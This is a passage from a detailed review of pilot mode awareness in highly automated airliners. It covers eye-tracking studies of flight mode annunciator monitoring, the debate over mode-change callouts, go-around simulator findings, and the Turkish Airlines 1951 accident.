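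The pilots' confusion when the aircraft stayed level fits the second explanation better. A pilot who had only misread the label could look again, see ALT and understand the problem. One who still did not know why the aircraft was level probably did not know how the submode worked. The study team concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding and weak feedback from the automation both contributed to the failures. Neither Mumaw and Billman nor Mumaw and colleagues say how many of the nine each explanation accounts for, and both could apply to the same pilot.

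Mumaw thought training was part of the reason airline pilots could fly only the 747-400 and still not know one of its modes. Training for pilots moving to a highly automated aircraft covered the basics, and airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job. But the system's behaviour can seem inconsistent in everyday flying, so pilots may never understand it well enough to predict what the automation will do in a new situation. Mumaw worked for Boeing, which had an interest in how blame was divided between pilots and displays, though he called for better displays as well as better training.

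Looking and knowing are also hard to separate, because what pilots know affects where they look. A pilot who knows that entering a new cruise altitude can put the aircraft into VNAV ALT has a reason to check the label straight afterwards. Some of the seven pilots with no recorded look may not have known there was anything to check. Better knowledge could therefore have helped any of the sixteen, including those seven, although the researchers did not test this by teaching some pilots about the submode before the flight.

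## The Boeing 737 crew study and the case for calling out mode changes

The Boeing 747-400 study could not show how often a second pilot would see a mode change that the first one missed. Some airlines require crews to call out mode changes, so that a pilot who sees a change tells the other pilot. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006), in *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, tracked the eyes of both pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. On average, an individual pilot never looked at the FMA after about 40% of mode changes. A two-pilot crew misses fewer changes, but how many fewer depends on whether the two pilots tend to miss the same ones.

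### Twelve flights from Amsterdam to London

The simulator had the displays of the 737 Next Generation, the family that includes the 737-800. Over twelve flights, the modes changed 418 times. Pilots selected 247 of these changes and the automation made the other 171. The researchers used the same time windows as the 747-400 team.

| Time until the pilot looked at the FMA | Share of mode changes |
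|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 47% |
| 10 to 20 seconds | 13% |
| Not within 20 seconds | About 40% |

The 747-400 pilots failed to look at the flight mode annunciator within 20 seconds after 31% to 40% of changes, depending on the kind of change. A separate team studying a different aircraft got much the same result.

Some of the looks in the first ten seconds were probably reactions to the mode changes rather than chance glances, a distinction the 747-400 totals could not settle. Pilots looked at the FMA within ten seconds after 47% of changes, but in the next ten seconds they looked after only about a quarter of the remaining 53%. Pilots glancing at random would have been as likely to look in the second ten seconds as in the first.

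Differences between pilots could produce a similar pattern only if they were extreme. Frequent scanners would tend to look early, leaving mostly infrequent scanners to look later. If half the pilots were frequent scanners and half infrequent, and none reacted to changes, the frequent scanners would have to look at the FMA in about 82% of ten-second periods and the others in about 13%.

What the pilots were reacting to is less clear. The box around a new label may have drawn their eyes. But pilots made 59% of the changes themselves, and checking the result after pressing a button would produce the same timing.

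Björklund and colleagues concluded that crews kept track of the automation in various ways and relied little on the FMA. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board after a 737 crash, Dekker (2009) argues that crews usually judge whether the automation is following their instructions by watching what the aircraft does. A pilot who works this way can miss many FMA labels without being confused about the flight, as long as the aircraft's behaviour reveals the mode in time.

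The number of flights doesn't tell us how many pilots took part. There could have been 24, if twelve crews flew once each, or twelve, if six crews flew twice. The flights may have come from VINTHEC II, a European research project that *Full-scale simulator experiment* (Zon, Neary and colleagues, 2003) describes. Dutch crews in that project flew what seems to have been the same route in a moving simulator, and Alfredson and Dekker were both on the report's distribution list. Each crew flew two experimental flights, so there could have been only twelve pilots.

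If these were the same flights, the pilots may have been busier than usual. The VINTHEC II crews had to deal with a quarrelsome passenger, another who seemed to be having a heart attack, and a PFD that failed twice.

The precision of the percentages depends on the number of crews as well as the number of mode changes, because the changes on any one flight involve the same two pilots. With about 35 changes per flight and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results on the same flight, the 418 changes would provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. The margin of error on the 40% figure would then be about ten percentage points instead of five. It would be wider still if the same crews flew twice.

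### What two pilots miss together

The pilot flying verified 56% of the changes and the pilot monitoring verified 65%. A higher rate makes sense for the pilot monitoring, but in a group this small, a few attentive individuals could account for the nine-point gap.

The 40% is the average share of changes that one pilot missed, not the share that both pilots missed. The average of 56% and 65% is 60.5%, which matches the 60% of changes that pilots verified within 20 seconds. Both pilots cannot have missed the same 40% of changes, because the pilot monitoring missed only 35%.

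If the two pilots' misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 15% of mode changes (44% × 35%). The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 35%, as the table shows. The last column assumes 35 mode changes per flight.

| How the two pilots' misses are related | Changes both miss | Number per flight |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot always looks when the other does not | 0% | 0 |
| Unrelated | 15% | 5 |
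| Correlation of 0.4 | 25% | 9 |
| Pilot monitoring misses only changes that the pilot flying also misses | 35% | 12 |

Even at 15%, a short flight would include about five mode changes that neither pilot looked at. Most of these would do no harm, because many mode changes are routine steps in a manoeuvre the crew has planned. The average doesn't show whether the missed changes include the few that could put the aircraft in the wrong place.

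### Whether two pilots miss the same changes

The two pilots' misses are likely to overlap because both hear the same radio calls and work through the same checklists. They also trained on the same system and have the same flight plan in mind, so an automatic change that surprises one will often surprise the other.

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tested whether pilots in the two roles divide their attention differently. Seventeen two-pilot crews from two British airlines wore eye-tracking glasses while flying arrivals at London Heathrow in a 737-400 simulator. Each pilot flew in both roles, with the autopilot on and with it off. Jarvis varied the order of these conditions between crews so that practice would not favour one of them. He measured the total time each pilot spent looking at the main instruments during 375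 seconds of manoeuvring before the final approach. Two captains' recordings failed, which left data from 32 pilots.

| Display | Pilot | Autopilot on | Autopilot off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Flying | 48 s | 213 s |
| Attitude | Monitoring | 40 s | 58 s |
| Navigation | Flying | 52 s | 18 s |
| Navigation | Monitoring | 50 s | 36 s |

With the autopilot off, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display more than half the time, because it is essential for flying by hand, while the pilot monitoring looked at the navigation display twice as long as the pilot flying did. With the autopilot on, most of the difference between the roles disappeared, and Jarvis found no significant difference on either display. Together, the two pilots looked at the attitude display for 88 seconds, compared with 271 seconds in manual flight.

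Jarvis called this parallel monitoring. He suggested that in some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been monitoring actively but attending to the same things. He explained it with a model in which people look more at places that stand out, often show something new and hold valuable information, and less at places that take effort to look at. With the autopilot on, a glance at the attitude display rarely reveals anything that requires action, so both pilots learn from experience to look there less.

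The same reasoning applies to the FMA, which both pilots see in the same place and which often shows nothing new. But Jarvis compared totals over several minutes, while the crew calculation depends on where each pilot looked after a particular change. Two pilots could each spend 50 seconds on the navigation display without ever looking at it at the same moment, so equal totals do not rule out unrelated misses, or even pilots taking turns.

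The results make unrelated misses less plausible, because they suggest that the same demands affect both pilots. Suppose half of all mode changes happen in busy periods, when the pilot flying misses 64% of changes and the pilot monitoring misses 55%, and the other half happen in quiet periods, when they miss 24% and 15%. The averages are still 44% and 35%. Even if the pilots' misses are unrelated within each period, both pilots miss the same change about 19% of the time overall and 35% of the time in busy periods.

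An early VINTHEC II test gives a more direct example of two pilots missing the same thing. Four airline crews flew a simulator laid out somewhat like an Airbus A320 while the fuel temperature slowly rose. After about 15 minutes, a page about the problem appeared automatically on a lower screen, and a warning sounded six minutes later. According to Zon and colleagues, three crews did not appear to notice the page until the warning.

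Four crews are too few to show whether the pilots' misses were related. If they were unrelated, one crew in four would notice the page even if each pilot had only a 13% chance of noticing it. The test does show that a second pilot is a weak safeguard when a silent change on a screen is easy for anyone to miss. Good teamwork did not seem to make the difference either, since the training captain who rated the crews from video judged that the crew that noticed early had poor teamwork.

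### How a callout could help

If the 737 pilots' misses were unrelated, their crews' mode changes would divide as follows:

| Who looked at the FMA | Share of mode changes |
|---|---|
| Both pilots | 36% |
| Only one pilot | 48% |
| Neither pilot | 15% |

A callout could help most in the cases in the middle row, nearly half of all changes, where one pilot had looked at the FMA and the other had not. If the pilot who looked had read the new label aloud, the other could have learned of the change and checked it. The second pilot might also know something about the mode that the first did not. In the 747-400 study, nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and still failed to prevent the late descent. A colleague who heard "VNAV ALT" and knew what it meant could have stepped in.

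A callout rule can help with the bottom row only if it makes pilots look at the FMA more often. A pilot who has to announce every change has a reason to check the FMA after each selection and to keep checking for automatic changes. A missing callout can also prompt the pilot monitoring to ask why, for example when the automation should have captured an altitude and nobody has called it. But the pilot monitoring will notice a missing callout only if they already expect the change, so this check fails when neither pilot expects it.

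Callouts also make the crew figures harder to interpret. A pilot who hears a callout may look at the FMA because of it, and an eye tracker will record that look as a second verification. The look helps the crew confirm the mode, but it is not evidence that the pilot would have caught the change alone. If many of the pilot monitoring's looks followed a callout, the 65% figure overstates how well that pilot would catch changes that the other pilot didn't call out. Those looks would also cluster on changes the other pilot had already seen, so the share that both missed would be higher than 15%.

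A pilot can read a mode label aloud correctly without either pilot knowing which mode is active. Dekker points out that the 737 uses the autothrottle label RETARD for two different modes. In a descent, it means the autothrottle is reducing thrust to idle and will later resume protecting the aircraft's speed. During an automatic landing, it means the autothrottle will keep thrust at idle and no longer protect the speed.

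A pilot can call out a mode correctly and still misunderstand what it does. AeroSafety World (2008), the journal of the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes Boeing researchers who found that some pilots wrongly assume all VNAV modes take their altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this could say "VNAV ALT" at the right moment and still expect the aircraft to descend on schedule.

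### The disagreement over requiring callouts

In 1996, an FAA team reported in *The Interfaces between Flight Crews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* that manufacturers and airlines disagreed about whether crews should call out mode changes. Airbus and Boeing still differ in emphasis. Under Airbus procedures, the pilot flying normally reads FMA changes aloud and the pilot monitoring confirms them. Boeing tells 737 crews to verify every mode change and describes announcing it as good practice.

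The FAA and its advisory committee on airline training emphasize checking and understanding the mode more than calling it out. Airlines don't have to follow advisory guidance, so two crews flying the same type of aircraft may have different rules.

Supporters of a strict rule can argue that pilots should not have to decide which changes matter. A pilot who doesn't understand VNAV ALT is unlikely to choose it as a change to call out. Calling every change also builds a habit that may last when the crew is busy, and pilots who have never flown together will know what to expect from each other.

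The main objection to calling out every mode change is the number of calls. On the Amsterdam to London flights, a crew that did so would have made about 35 callouts per flight, and the other pilot's replies would have brought the total to about 70. Many would have come during the climb and descent, when pilots are also talking to controllers and running checklists. A rule that covered only automatic changes would have cut the number to about 14.

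Under a narrower rule, pilots would announce only the changes they are less likely to have caused or expected. But it would not cover a selection that produces the wrong mode, and the 747-400 pilots failed to check about a third of their own selections. It could also confuse crews, because one button press can lead to both a selected change and several automatic ones, as in the climb from 5,000 to 10,000 feet.

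### Missed calls and empty calls

Pilots may skip a callout even when their airline requires it. *Airborne cognitive systems in search of an appropriate context*, Goteman's (2006) doctoral thesis at Lund University, included a study of how pilots balanced required FMA callouts against other tasks. He found that pilots adapted the procedure, and he saw this as part of a wider pattern of crews adjusting formal procedures to fit the work, even in a highly regulated cockpit. A missing callout may therefore reflect a choice between tasks, since a pilot can see a new mode and decide that answering the controller is more urgent.

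In *Vigilance Impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) looked at why pilots miss things they are supposed to monitor and report. They observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring, including required callouts. In laboratory studies, people who watch for rare events usually get worse over time. The pilots' performance did not decline this way, but they missed calls when other tasks interrupted their monitoring.

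When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported a great deal of mind-wandering. They often saved it for periods when it was unlikely to affect their monitoring, but if no such period came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed calls. This is a problem for a callout rule, which relies on the same attention it is meant to support. A pilot may fail to notice a change because they are busy, or because they have little to do and are thinking about something else.

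Casner and Schooler's results also help explain why both pilots could miss the same change. Interruptions such as radio calls often affect both at once. One pilot's mind may wander while the other stays alert, although both are more likely to drift during a long, quiet cruise.

Pilots can also make a callout without checking the display. In a safety alert, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, warned about such rote callouts and described a 737 that crashed after take-off from Douala in Cameroon. The captain called out "command", meaning that the autopilot was engaged, because he thought he had engaged it. It had not engaged, and the aircraft kept rolling until the crew lost control. In another accident, in Madrid, the flaps of an MD-82 were still retracted when the first officer called out the correct take-off setting instead of the one on the indicator.

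These callouts may have been worse than none, because a colleague who hears the expected word has less reason to check. A pilot can easily make the same error with an FMA by pressing LVL CHG and saying "level change" without looking to see whether the mode engaged. An observer would record the callout as correct, and only an eye tracker would show that the pilot had never looked. The accidents show that rote callouts can contribute to a crash, but they were chosen to illustrate the danger, so they can't be used to estimate how often pilots make such calls.

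The NTSB advised pilots to slow down enough to see and verify each indication, and to check that the aircraft's performance agrees with it. It also warned them not to anticipate a colour change. This is good advice for the 737's FMA, because a pilot who expects the aircraft to capture the glideslope could read the right letters and announce the capture while the label is still white, which means the mode is only armed.

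Sarter heard similar concerns in three focus groups with a total of twelve aviation professionals, including airline pilots, instructors, check airmen (pilots who assess other pilots), safety and human factors specialists, and flight deck designers. The groups discussed how airlines teach pilots to scan their instruments, why monitoring breaks down and how display design affects it. Participants said pilots sometimes skip required callouts or tune them out when a colleague makes them, but they still thought callouts were useful in training and in critical phases of flight.

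Twelve people from different professions can describe these problems but not show how common they are. Their views fit the other evidence that callouts compete with other work and can become automatic. They also suggest a reason to call out fewer changes, since a pilot who hears dozens of routine calls on every flight may stop listening to them. In training, an instructor can use callouts to check what a student has noticed, then ask what the mode will do next. This benefit does not require pilots to call out every change throughout their careers.

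### An experiment that would test callouts

None of these studies assigned some crews to call out mode changes and others to stay silent, so they cannot show whether callouts help crews notice an important mode change. Even if crews who called out more changes also looked at the FMA more often, the callouts might not be the cause, because attentive crews would probably do more of both.

Zon and colleagues reported a similar link in the VINTHEC II flights, where crews who spoke more, and crews who spoke more in the future tense, tended to perform better. An experienced pilot rated them from video recordings that included their conversation, so the talk itself could have influenced the ratings. But the result raises the possibility that a crew benefits more from discussing the next mode than from reading out the current one. A pilot who hears "It won't descend in VNAV ALT" can check that prediction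 without first having to work out what "VNAV ALT" implies.

A useful experiment would have crews fly the same flight under different callout rules. One group could call out every mode change, another could call out only automatic changes, and a third could check the FMA silently. A fourth group could also be included that had to say what the aircraft would do next. The flight would need to include a mode that was wrong for the situation, such as VNAV ALT shortly before the planned descent. Eye tracking would show whether each rule made pilots look at the FMA, and their actions would show whether they understood the mode in time.

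Such an experiment would have to be large. The 747-400 results imply that about 36% of crews would correct VNAV ALT in time if the two pilots acted independently. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 36% to 60%, researchers would need about 67 crews in each group, whereas Jarvis had seventeen in total.

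## Approaches and go-arounds: monitoring when many modes change at once

During a go-around, an abandoned landing followed by a climb, one crew in an Airbus A330 simulator had nine mode changes to follow in less than two minutes. The crews who flew from Amsterdam to London had about 35 over a whole flight. In a go-around the crew adds thrust, raises the nose, retracts the flaps one step and brings up the landing gear. They also have to answer the controller, who may give them a new heading or altitude to select on the mode control panel. Each selection can change a mode, and the automation makes further mode changes as the aircraft climbs.

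Crews rarely fly go-arounds outside a simulator. *Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution* (Dehais, Behrend and colleagues, 2017) gives survey figures of about one go-around a year for a medium-haul crew and one every five to ten years for a long-haul crew. In its *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), the French air accident investigator, the BEA, counted at least 25 accidents and serious incidents between 1985 and 2010 in which crews lost control of the flight path during or at the end of a go-around. These events killed 954 people.

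### Nine mode changes in an A330

The A330 crew had prepared to climb to 5,000 feet, but the controller told them to stop at 2,500. They set the new altitude only as the aircraft was passing 3,000 feet. The BEA lists these combinations of active labels:

| Autothrust | Pitch | Roll | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAN TOGA | SRS | GA TRK | Pilot pushes the thrust levers forward |
| MAN TOGA | OP CLB | HDG | Crew selects a climb and a heading |
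| SPEED | V/S +3700 | HDG | Crew sets 2,500 feet when already above it |
| THR IDLE | OP DES | HDG | Crew pulls the altitude knob to descend |
| SPEED | ALT* | HDG | Aircraft approaches 2,500 feet |
| THR CLB | OP CLB | HDG | Crew climbs again, to 5,000 feet |

MAN TOGA means the pilot has set go-around thrust with the levers. SRS controls speed in the initial climb, and GA TRK keeps the aircraft on its track over the ground. OP DES is open descent, the mode in the Bangalore accident, and OP CLB is open climb. ALT* captures the selected altitude.

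The change to V/S is the dangerous one. When the crew set the automation to level off at 2,500 feet, it held a climb of 3,700 feet a minute instead. The selected altitude was still displayed, so some crews expected the aircraft to level off there. According to the BEA, the only sign of the change was the V/S label.

On average, an A330 go-around had five or six mode changes and a Boeing 777 go-around had two or three. The A330 go-arounds lasted about 90 seconds, so nine changes would come roughly ten seconds apart, and the box around one new label would disappear just before the next label appeared. Changes this close together also make visual verification harder to measure, because with a 20-second window, a single glance at the FMA could count as a check of two or three changes.

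### Eleven crews and an unexpected instruction

The BEA analysed eleven crews, five in a Boeing 777 simulator and six in an A330. The pilots knew that the researchers were studying how they scanned their instruments, but not that they would have to go around. Each crew flew three go-arounds, with both pilots wearing eye trackers.

At Lyon, the controller ordered a go-around when the aircraft was less than 200 feet above the ground. The published route was a straight climb to 5,000 feet, but the controller told the crew to turn left to a heading of 340 and level off at 2,500 feet. The crew then diverted to Marseille, where a tailwind forced another go-around, again with a lower altitude limit than the published one. After swapping roles, they flew the last go-around on autopilot along the published route. The BEA studied the Lyon go-around most closely because it surprised the crews most.

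Before the go-around, crews had called out and checked almost every mode change. During it, eight of the eleven pilots flying called out the initial modes, one pilot monitoring did so instead, and two crews said nothing. Crews called out few of the later changes. *Go-around manoeuver* (Rome, Adam and colleagues, 2012), an early report on the same sessions, describes a more gradual decline. In the nine sessions with at least three mode changes, five pilots flying announced the third change, and callouts became sparse from about the fifth.

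Pilots gave sensible reasons both for reading out the modes and for staying silent. One said he had kept quiet so as not to interrupt his colleague, who was retracting the flaps. Another read out the modes because doing so "gets me back on track".

The drop in callouts did not mean that pilots had stopped looking. The BEA measured where they spent their time during the Lyon go-around:

| Area | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
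|---|---|---|
| Artificial horizon | 51.7% | 12.4% |
| Speed | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Altitude | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| FMA | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Mode control panel | 4.6% | 17.1% |
| Navigation display | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Other areas, mainly flaps, gear and radio | 5.9% | 25.7% |

Both pilots spent about 6% of their time looking at the FMA, more than twice the 2.5% average in the 747-400 study, but they also had far more to read. In a 90-second go-around, 6% is about five and a half seconds, or roughly one second for each mode change on the A330.

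The pilot flying's share rose to 11.6% in the last go-around. The BEA attributes this to the autopilot, which needed monitoring and freed the pilot from flying by hand. That is plausible, but the crew had also just flown two go-arounds, the controller did not change the route, and a different pilot was flying. Several eye-tracking recordings were unusable, leaving data from only seven pilots flying. The comparison suggests that a lighter workload leaves more time to look at the FMA, but it does not show how much of the increase was due to the autopilot.

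### Which errors involved an unnoticed mode

Dehais and colleagues studied twelve crews flying the Lyon go-around. They describe the BEA's simulator study as the core of their article, and eleven of their crews appear to be the BEA's eleven, so their results do not independently confirm the BEA's. The crews' errors match case by case, including a heading of 240 entered instead of 340 and an altitude overshoot of 1,400 feet. The remaining crew forgot to raise the landing gear.

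Eight of the twelve crews made at least one error. Six strayed from the assigned path by more than the researchers' limits of 20 degrees or 200 feet, or reached those limits. The two accounts together make it possible to judge whether a better reading of the FMA would have helped:

| Deviation | Main cause | Could the FMA have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40° off heading | Pilot monitoring entered 240 instead of 340 | No, the heading mode was correct |
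| 25° off heading | Pilot flying turned too far by hand | No, the heading mode was correct |
| 500 feet too high | Crew did not enter the 2,500-foot limit | No, the automation had no such target |
| 600 feet too high | Crew entered the limit late | Only after the aircraft was already too high |
| 1,400 feet too high | Crew entered the limit late, then the mode changed to V/S | Yes, for part of the overshoot |
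| Turned to 030 instead of 340, and 200 feet too high | Navigation mode replaced heading mode | Yes, for the turn |

An unnoticed mode change clearly contributed to only two of the six. The others mostly involved a wrong or missing target, or a pilot who was not following the guidance. The study's error rate therefore measures how crews cope with a sudden, complicated task, of which mode awareness is one part.

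For example, the pilot who went 25 degrees off heading concentrated for 22 seconds on reaching the right altitude while the aircraft drifted. The BEA found that his eyes moved only between the altimeter, the flight director's pitch bar and the FMA, so he was looking at the FMA repeatedly during the error. The FMA could not show him the drift, because it shows which guidance is active but not whether a pilot flying by hand is following it. His colleague was looking back and forth between the flaps and the speed, and also missed the drift.

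The 1,400-foot overshoot had more to do with the mode. The captain was flying with the autopilot on and took over entering the heading and altitude. The co-pilot called out that they were climbing through 3,000 feet, but the captain did not stop the climb. The aircraft overshot by about 400 feet before the crew asked the controller to confirm the altitude. It climbed another 600 feet in V/S mode, which held a climb of 3,800 feet a minute for ten seconds, and momentum carried it the last 400 feet. The altitude warning sounded for 40 seconds.

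It is uncertain whether the captain noticed the change to V/S. One passage in the BEA's English translation implies that he did, while another calls the change undetected. The BEA recorded a look at the FMA and a callout of "SPEED", the new autothrust label, but no callout of V/S. This is consistent with a pilot looking at the FMA and noticing only half of the change. However, the captain's eye-tracking data were too unreliable for the BEA to include in its averages, so this session can't establish whether he noticed V/S.

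The wrong turn is the clearest case of a missed mode. The pilot monitoring had briefly engaged heading mode, but the pilot flying did not realize this and told him to pull the knob, which would have engaged it. The pilot monitoring pushed the knob instead, which engaged navigation mode. The pilot flying then looked only at the flight director for eleven seconds, not at the FMA. He followed the flight director's guidance along the programmed route and away from the heading the controller had assigned.

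According to the BEA, crews who noticed a change to V/S acted immediately. The nine 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT did not, perhaps because that label is harder to interpret than "V/S +3700", which is plainly wrong for an aircraft that should be levelling off.

### Two busy pilots

In Jarvis's experiment, the two pilots looked at much the same instruments when the autopilot was on. In the Lyon go-around, they looked at different ones, which should have made it easier for one pilot to catch what the other missed. But Dehais and colleagues report that the pilot monitoring failed to detect the deviation in five of the six crews that deviated. Four of the six pilots flying had not checked what their colleague entered on the panel.

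Pilots monitoring were often too busy with other tasks to monitor. Two concentrated on the mode control panel, one for more than 12 seconds and the other for more than 15, while the aircraft left its path. Pilots are trained to glance at the PFD while entering a target, but none of the pilots monitoring did so. Three others were busy with the flaps and the associated speed limits.

At times, more than 12 seconds also passed without either pilot looking at airspeed, and more than 14 seconds without either looking at altitude. At 3,800 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs almost 900 feet in 14 seconds. The length of these gaps did not differ measurably between crews that stayed on path and crews that strayed, though with only twelve crews, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

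Dehais and colleagues found that pilots monitoring in the less successful crews spent about 40% less time looking at airspeed. A pilot who is dealing with a mistake has less time to watch the airspeed, so this does not show that watching it prevents errors. The finding also provides no evidence about the FMA, which the researchers left out of their statistical analysis because they considered only the six areas pilots looked at most.

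### Why NASA's figure is higher

In a larger NASA simulator study in 2013, ten airline crews flew more than 230 approaches to Memphis in a simulator based on the Boeing 787, with heavy traffic, bad weather and equipment failures. Dill and Young (2015), in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, report that at least one pilot was looking at the FMA for about 12% of the flight. The pilot monitoring looked at it once every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying once every 9.5 seconds.

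NASA's 12% counts time when either pilot was looking, which explains a large part of the gap between it and the 2.5% in the 747-400 study, but not all of it. If two pilots each looked 2.5% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would be looking about 5% of the time. At the BEA's 6% per pilot, the same calculation gives 11.6%, which is close to NASA's figure.

Flight phase probably explains some of the remaining difference. NASA's flights were all approaches, whereas the 747-400 average also covered cruise, when modes can stay the same for long periods. But phase cannot explain all of it, because the 747-400 pilots spent only 2% of their time looking at the FMA even on approach with the autopilot engaged. The NASA scenarios were also more complicated, and the two teams used different displays and eye-tracking systems.

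Dill and Young found that pilots looked at the FMA slightly less around a mode change, from five seconds before it to five seconds after, than over the whole flight. They concluded that pilots could easily miss a change. The comparison is a weak test of whether pilots react to changes, because half of each window comes before there is anything to react to. A pilot selecting a mode is probably looking at the mode selection panel in those first five seconds, which could hide a small increase in looking at the FMA afterwards.

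In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues describe a later NASA experiment, from 2016, in which eleven crews had a radar altimeter fail at about 1,600 feet. The failure put the automation into modes meant for touchdown, and the FMA changed to IDLE and ROLLOUT FLARE. Eight of the eleven pilots flying looked at the FMA within five seconds of the change, but in five flights the pilot monitoring took more than 18 seconds.

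That is surprising if the pilot monitoring normally looks every 4.1 seconds, because someone glancing at random at that rate would go 18 seconds without a look only about 1% of the time. The two experiments used different crews and scenarios, but a pilot who checks the FMA often over a whole approach may still be busy with something else when an important label changes.

Looking at the FMA early did not always lead to a quick response either. Several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation, and some never mentioned the mode change although the eye tracker recorded them looking at or near the label. In one flight, the pilot monitoring took 35 seconds to look at the FMA. The pilot flying had glanced at it earlier, but neither said anything about the new modes. None of the 22 pilots had experienced this failure before, so some may have seen the labels without understanding why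 they had appeared.

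## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214: displayed modes and lost airspeed

The altimeter failure that NASA simulated in 2016 had contributed to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, on 25 February 2009. The aircraft came down 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, and nine of the 135 people on board died. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. In both accidents, the engines stayed at idle while the airspeed fell, and both pilots' FMAs showed for more than a minute a mode in which the autothrottle would not maintain airspeed.

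Flight recorders record what the automation did and what the pilots said, but not where they looked. In both cases, whether anyone read or understood the mode label can only be inferred.

### RETARD at 2,000 feet

A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a radio signal's return. The 737 has two, and the autothrottle normally uses the left-hand one. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left-hand altimeter began giving wrong readings shortly after take-off. During the approach it gave a height of -8 feet. The system treated this as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right-hand altimeter, which was working.

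Just before touchdown, the autothrottle closes the throttles by entering a mode called retard flare, which the FMA displays as RETARD. It enters this mode when four conditions are met:

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is in a speed mode, such as MCP SPD.
4. The aircraft is not levelling off at a selected altitude or holding one.

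The false reading met the first condition, and the crew met the second by selecting flaps 15. After that, only the altitude hold at 2,000 feet kept the autothrottle out of its landing mode.

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glideslope. To get down to it, the crew selected V/S with a descent of 1,400 feet a minute. Selecting V/S normally puts the autothrottle in MCP SPD, but here it met the last condition for RETARD. The pitch column therefore showed V/S, as the crew expected, while the autothrottle column showed RETARD, which they had not selected.

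Three pilots were in the cockpit. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was flying, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

| Time | Autothrottle label | Thrust levers | Airspeed | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | MCP SPD | Under speed control | 175 knots, falling | Captain announced the localizer |
| By 10:24:23 | RETARD | Moved to idle | 168 knots | Nothing about the mode |
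| 10:24:36 | RETARD | Idle | Between 158 and 169 knots | Safety pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirmed it |
| 10:25:17 | RETARD | Idle | Falling | Captain started the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | RETARD | Idle | Fell below the selected 144 knots | Checklist continued |
| About 10:25:38 | RETARD | Idle | About 126 knots; box around the figure turned amber and flashed | Nothing about the speed |
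| 10:25:47 | RETARD | Pushed forward, then pulled back by the autothrottle | 107 knots | Safety pilot warned of low speed, and the captain took control |
| 10:25:56 | Autothrottle off | Fully forward | Too slow to recover | – |

At 10:25:47, the control columns began to shake, which warns pilots that the wings are close to losing lift. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but he probably let go when the captain took over, and the autothrottle closed them again. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust, and by then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

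### Whether the crew saw RETARD

The flight recorders show that the autothrottle was in RETARD for about a minute and a half and that nobody mentioned it. The Dutch Safety Board thought it "entirely possible" that the crew did not notice the label. It cited simulator research in support, including the 737 study by Björklund and colleagues and an early paper from the 747-400 team. Because the Board relied partly on those studies to explain the accident, the accident is not independent evidence that pilots miss FMA changes.

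The crew's silence has other possible explanations too. A pilot might have read RETARD and taken it for the normal idle mode used in a descent, which has the same label. Or a pilot might have thought the label odd but been too busy to say so. In less than two minutes, the crew had to descend onto the glideslope, talk to two controllers, extend the flaps and run a late checklist.

The crew also had no reason to question idle thrust at first, because they needed to descend and slow down at the same time. The Board estimated that the aircraft did what they wanted for about 75 seconds. After that, to detect the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, they had to notice that the throttles had not moved forward again.

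The Board identified six other flights that had the same failure and landed safely, two of them in the accident aircraft on the two previous days. Each crew disconnected the autothrottle, usually along with an autopilot. On at least four of the six flights, the aircraft was already on the glideslope in a stable approach, where thrust levers moving to idle would look wrong. Those crews may have noticed the problem from the levers or the airspeed without reading RETARD.

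The pilots of flight 1951 also failed to mention signs outside the FMA. The flight director bars disappeared from the captain's display, and an amber light warned against arming the speedbrakes. The crew moved the speedbrake lever in and out of position several times without discussing the warning. It seems more likely that they were short of time than that they had particular trouble noticing mode labels.

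If a pilot had read RETARD and recognized that it was wrong, there were simple remedies. The pilots could have disconnected the autothrottle and added thrust, held the thrust levers forward by hand, or begun a go-around. None of these required knowing the cause, which they could not have worked out because their manuals did not explain that the left altimeter could affect the autothrottle.

### Boeing's reliance on pilots to intervene

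Boeing had reviewed this failure in 2004, after an airline reported two cases of the autothrottle entering RETARD on approach, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings and indications to intervene. The 747-400 study, whose team included Boeing researchers, had already shown how often pilots fail to check mode changes. Boeing was also counting on other indications, such as airspeed, but its conclusion still depended on the crew noticing at least one indication in time.

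From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and blocked RETARD if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had autothrottles that could not use this software. Tests after the accident showed that the software did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

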